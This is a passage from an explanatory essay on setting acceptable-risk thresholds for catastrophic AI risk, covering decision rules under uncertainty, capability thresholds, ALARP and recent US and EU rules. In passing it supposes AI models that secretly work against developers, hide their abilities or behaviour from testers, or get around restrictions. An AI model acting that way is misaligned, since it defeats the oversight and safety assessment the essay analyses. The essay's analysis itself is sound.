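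One of the two kinds of evidence is also easier to find than the other. In the invented example of a search for models that secretly work against their developers, a discovery multiplied the odds of danger by 30, while an empty search divided them by only about 1.4. A single discovery raises the lowest forecast from 0.1% to 2.9%, which puts every forecast above the 1% limit. An empty search lowers the highest forecast only from 20% to about 15%. Bringing it below 1% would take ten independent empty searches, and searches with the same blind spots are not independent.

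All this assumes that the limit applies to the overall probability, which includes doubts about whether alignment is easy. That makes more sense for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because people would die just the same whether the cause was a mistaken belief or bad luck. If 95% confidence of being below the limit were enough, those doubts could be left out. A sceptic whose overall estimate of 0.1% comes from a small doubt that alignment is easy could claim, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in a million.

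Even the lowest forecast, 0.1%, may be too high. People who find the whole idea absurd seldom join forecasting tournaments about it, and those who do join tend to give round percentages. The real risk could be one in a billion. But someone who gives the 0.1% forecast a 1% chance of being right, and assumes there is no risk otherwise, still has an overall estimate of one in 100,000, which is ten times the limit for the century. Getting below that limit requires 99.9% confidence that the forecast is too high. About 93% confidence is enough to get below the annual limit of one in a million, so the possibility that the forecast is too high matters much more under that limit. It matters very little under Stuart Russell's far stricter one.

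### Would a tiny limit forbid everything?

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a huge reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. In the same way, anyone could stop any activity by claiming it has a tiny chance of ending the world.

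In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price discusses this objection while defending the principle that the worse a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before we take it seriously. He accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but says it isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". As a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk, he uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per ten million flights. The lowest AI forecast is 10,000 times higher, though the two figures are hardly comparable because one is per flight and the other per century.

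The reply isn't quite complete, because a mugger could also claim a 10% chance. Price relies on the standing of the people making the claim, who include some of the leading scientists in the field, but they have no record of forecasting catastrophes correctly. Still, the case doesn't depend on trusting the most worried of them. The sceptics in the 2023 exchange, who took part because they disagreed, still put the chance at about 0.1%.

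A harder version of the objection concerns limits that tighten as the harm grows. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills 10 × *N* people may have an annual probability of at most

10⁻⁵ ÷ *N*².

For an event that kills 1,000 people, the rule limits the probability to one in a billion a year. Nobody meant the rule for extinction, but extending it to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. Nobody could show that a power grid or a new medicine meets that limit.

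A sensible regulator would ask for a positive reason to worry before demanding proof of safety, and there is such a reason for AI but not for a new painkiller. Price compares the burden of proof for AI risk with that in criminal justice, where the prosecution has the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person does so much harm. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction would be even worse, so Price puts the burden on those who want to dismiss the concern.

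### When the range includes the limit

An assessor who can't choose between 0.1% and 20% can keep the whole range as an interval, or *imprecise*, probability. The lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest values the assessor considers reasonable. One way to interpret them is as prices for bets. The assessor would pay at most $1 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if the catastrophe happens, would sell one for no less than $200, and would neither buy nor sell at prices in between.

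Someone who has to act also needs a decision rule. Suppose the benefit of releasing a model is 1 and the harm from a catastrophe is 100. If *p* is the probability that the release causes a catastrophe, the release's expected value is 1 − 100*p*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is below 1%. A company might also be able to offer a restricted release with half the benefit and one-fiftieth of the risk.

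| Option | Expected value if *p* is 0.1% | Expected value if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0.9 | −19 |
| Restricted release | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

Consider first only full release and no release. The *maximin* rule compares the worst expected values and chooses no release, since 0 is better than −19. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a more permissive rule, called *E-admissibility*, which allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the interval. It permits either choice. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a weighted average of an option's best and worst values. With a weight of *a* on the worst, full release scores

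0.9 × (1 − *a*) − 19 × *a*,

which is positive only if *a* is below about 4.5%. Someone would have to be very optimistic to release the model on those terms.

The restricted release is better than not releasing at every probability in the interval. With this option added, Levi's rule excludes not releasing, and the maximin rule picks the restricted release. Both results hold wherever the risk falls between 0.1% and 20%. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related approach from climate planning, *robust decision making*, which tests each option against many plausible futures, but they add that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

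If the loss from a catastrophe is a million instead of 100, the break-even probability is one in a million, and all three rules reject both kinds of release. The rules give different answers only when the interval includes the break-even probability.

Interval probabilities represent ignorance accurately, but each rule for using them has a drawback. Maximin gives a veto to the most worried forecaster whom the assessor takes seriously. If the top of the interval rose to 90%, even the restricted release would have a negative worst case. Levi's rule lets a company do what it already wanted to do if one credible forecaster is optimistic enough. The restricted release is also attractive only because the example assumes that restrictions cut the risk fiftyfold. If they cut it thirtyfold, the worst case would be negative. If the model could get around the restrictions, they might barely reduce the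 risk at all.

### Using a limit to set other limits

Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues propose a more limited role for risk thresholds. In *direct* use, a company estimates the risk from a model and compares it with the threshold before going ahead. In the more limited, *indirect* use, the threshold helps to set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. Assessors choose a risk threshold, model how an ability such as designing biological weapons could lead to harm, and then look for the level of ability at which the risk would be too high without new safeguards. Before a release, testers only have to check whether the model has reached that level, which is far easier than estimating the risk. American nuclear regulators use their safety goals in a similar way, to judge whether plants need new equipment.

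Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly indirectly, with direct use as an addition. In both uses, they want the thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. If a model exceeds a risk threshold, for example, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. If an estimate suggests that a capability threshold is too loose, the company may still keep it if it has good reasons to distrust the estimate. This flexibility is reasonable while estimates are poor, but it also makes risk thresholds easy for a company in a hurry to disregard.

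Supporters of risk thresholds give several reasons for having them. A risk threshold limits harm to society, which is what the public cares about, whereas a capability threshold may be set on a capability that turns out to be harmless. A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. If it measures every danger in the same units, it can notice, for example, if its rules for cyberattacks tolerate ten times as much risk as its rules for biological weapons. A limit on risk also leaves developers free to invent better safeguards, while a list of required safeguards soon goes out of date.

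The main argument against thresholds is that the estimates are so unreliable. Koessler and colleagues also mention the difficulty of deciding which of a general-purpose technology's many effects to include, and of agreeing on how to value human life or future generations. Another objection is that if an estimate above the limit stops a release, the people who calculate it have a motive to produce a lower one. The estimates leave so much room for judgement that they may be able to do this without being dishonest.

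The Space Shuttle shows how large the effect could be. According to Price, NASA's management told the commission on the 1986 *Challenger* disaster that it aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

To reduce this problem, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies use outside assessors and give each step of a scenario to a different one. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the final estimate. But that assessor also can't see how the steps depend on one another, and overlooking this dependence tends to make it too low. Indirect use also weakens the incentive, because assessors set the capability threshold before any particular release depends on it.

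For misalignment, a capability threshold works best while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever their aims, provided they don't hide their abilities from testers. Once a model passes the threshold, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, which requires an estimate of risk. Companies have said little about how they would judge this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework at 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because it has no criteria for acceptable misalignment risk.

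### Reducing risk without knowing its size

Many industries use two limits instead of one. Above the upper limit a risk is unacceptable, and below the lower one it needs no further work. Between the two, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics call the principle vague and say it can stifle innovation.

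In the middle zone, an assessor needs to know how much a safeguard reduces the risk. Take a catastrophe that costs $800 trillion, and suppose that a safeguard costs $1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. If a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, the developer has to add the safeguard whenever the risk is above

$1 billion ÷ $800 trillion = 1 in 800,000.

Every forecast from 0.1% to 20% is far above that level, so the developer has to pay for the safeguard whichever forecast is right. A year's delay that costs $200 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk is a harder case, because ALARP requires it only if the risk is above 0.25%, and some forecasts are higher and others lower.

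ALARP is therefore good at justifying cheap precautions, but it can't replace the upper limit. A developer that has adopted every practicable safeguard passes the test for the middle zone even if its system still has a 5% risk of catastrophe. Whether the system belongs in that zone depends on the absolute level of risk, and nobody can provide that figure.

#### Compared with what?

A marginal-risk comparison measures how much a new model adds to a baseline risk. Koessler and colleagues prefer this for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, as long as the increase is expressed in absolute terms. Absolute terms matter because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Misalignment has no baseline without AI, so the marginal risk is the whole risk, and the comparison doesn't make it easier to estimate.

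Companies often choose other baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. A company that compares itself with reckless competitors could justify almost any level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let the absolute risk grow unnoticed. If each of 20 releases raises the annual risk by a tenth, each increase looks small, but the risk ends up nearly seven times higher.

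An advantage of comparing two similar models is that a test's errors can cancel out. If the test misses half the bad behaviour in both, both estimates are too low, but the ratio between them is still right. The ratio is wrong if the newer model is better at hiding its behaviour. Showing that a model is no more dangerous than the last one proves that it meets a risk limit only if someone has already shown that the last one did.

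### What current rules ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring a risk threshold. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the European Union's AI Act. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign it commit to specifying what risks they will accept and to deciding on that basis whether to develop, sell or use a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the companies choose the acceptable level themselves but must define it in advance, in measurable tiers based on what the model can do.

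The code requires at least a qualitative judgement of risk and allows, but does not require, a probability. Ziosi and colleagues report that a company may give a percentage range combined with an amount of damage in euros, but that "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high" impact, is also acceptable. The code also calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. It is less clear how to add a margin to "moderate" than to a number, and Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave the margin out.

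American states mostly require a documented process. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make the largest developers publish a catastrophic-risk framework, report on new models and disclose serious incidents (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers must assess the risk and summarise their assessment, which takes some qualitative judgement, but neither law requires a probability or sets a maximum level of risk. Akerman, a law firm, notes that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

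Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template and adds that check. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that from 2028 an independent auditor will examine each large developer's compliance and internal controls every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

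The audit should make it harder for a company to ignore its own promises. But it tests whether the developer follows its procedures, not whether the resulting risk is small, so a developer whose framework tolerated a 5% risk could apparently pass. The law defines how severe a catastrophe has to be but doesn't specify an acceptable probability. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* gives the severity threshold as mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, including damage by systems beyond meaningful human control.

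Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed federal legislation that would go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster from AI development depends on what developers and governments do, rather than being fixed like a roll of "grim cosmic dice", and that the right choices can make it "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The risk surely does depend on people's choices, but some risk remains after a developer has made its choices, and a government needs a way to judge whether "very small" is small enough.

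Under the plan, as summarised in Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers including loss of control, and the government could block a model that poses an "unacceptable risk to the public". That judgement is qualitative, and Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to keep it from being arbitrary. Like the Illinois threshold, the one in an earlier draft bill from Anthropic concerns the size of the harm. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), that bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

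In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell urges governments to "set acceptable levels of risk" for each type of consequence. A government that did so would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. If officials have the power to block models, they seem to have to show that the risk is too high. If the limit is 1% and forecasts range from 0.1% to 20%, they can't show this, so the company may release its model. Aviation regulators make the manufacturer show that the risk is low enough, and under that rule the same forecasts would keep the model off the market.
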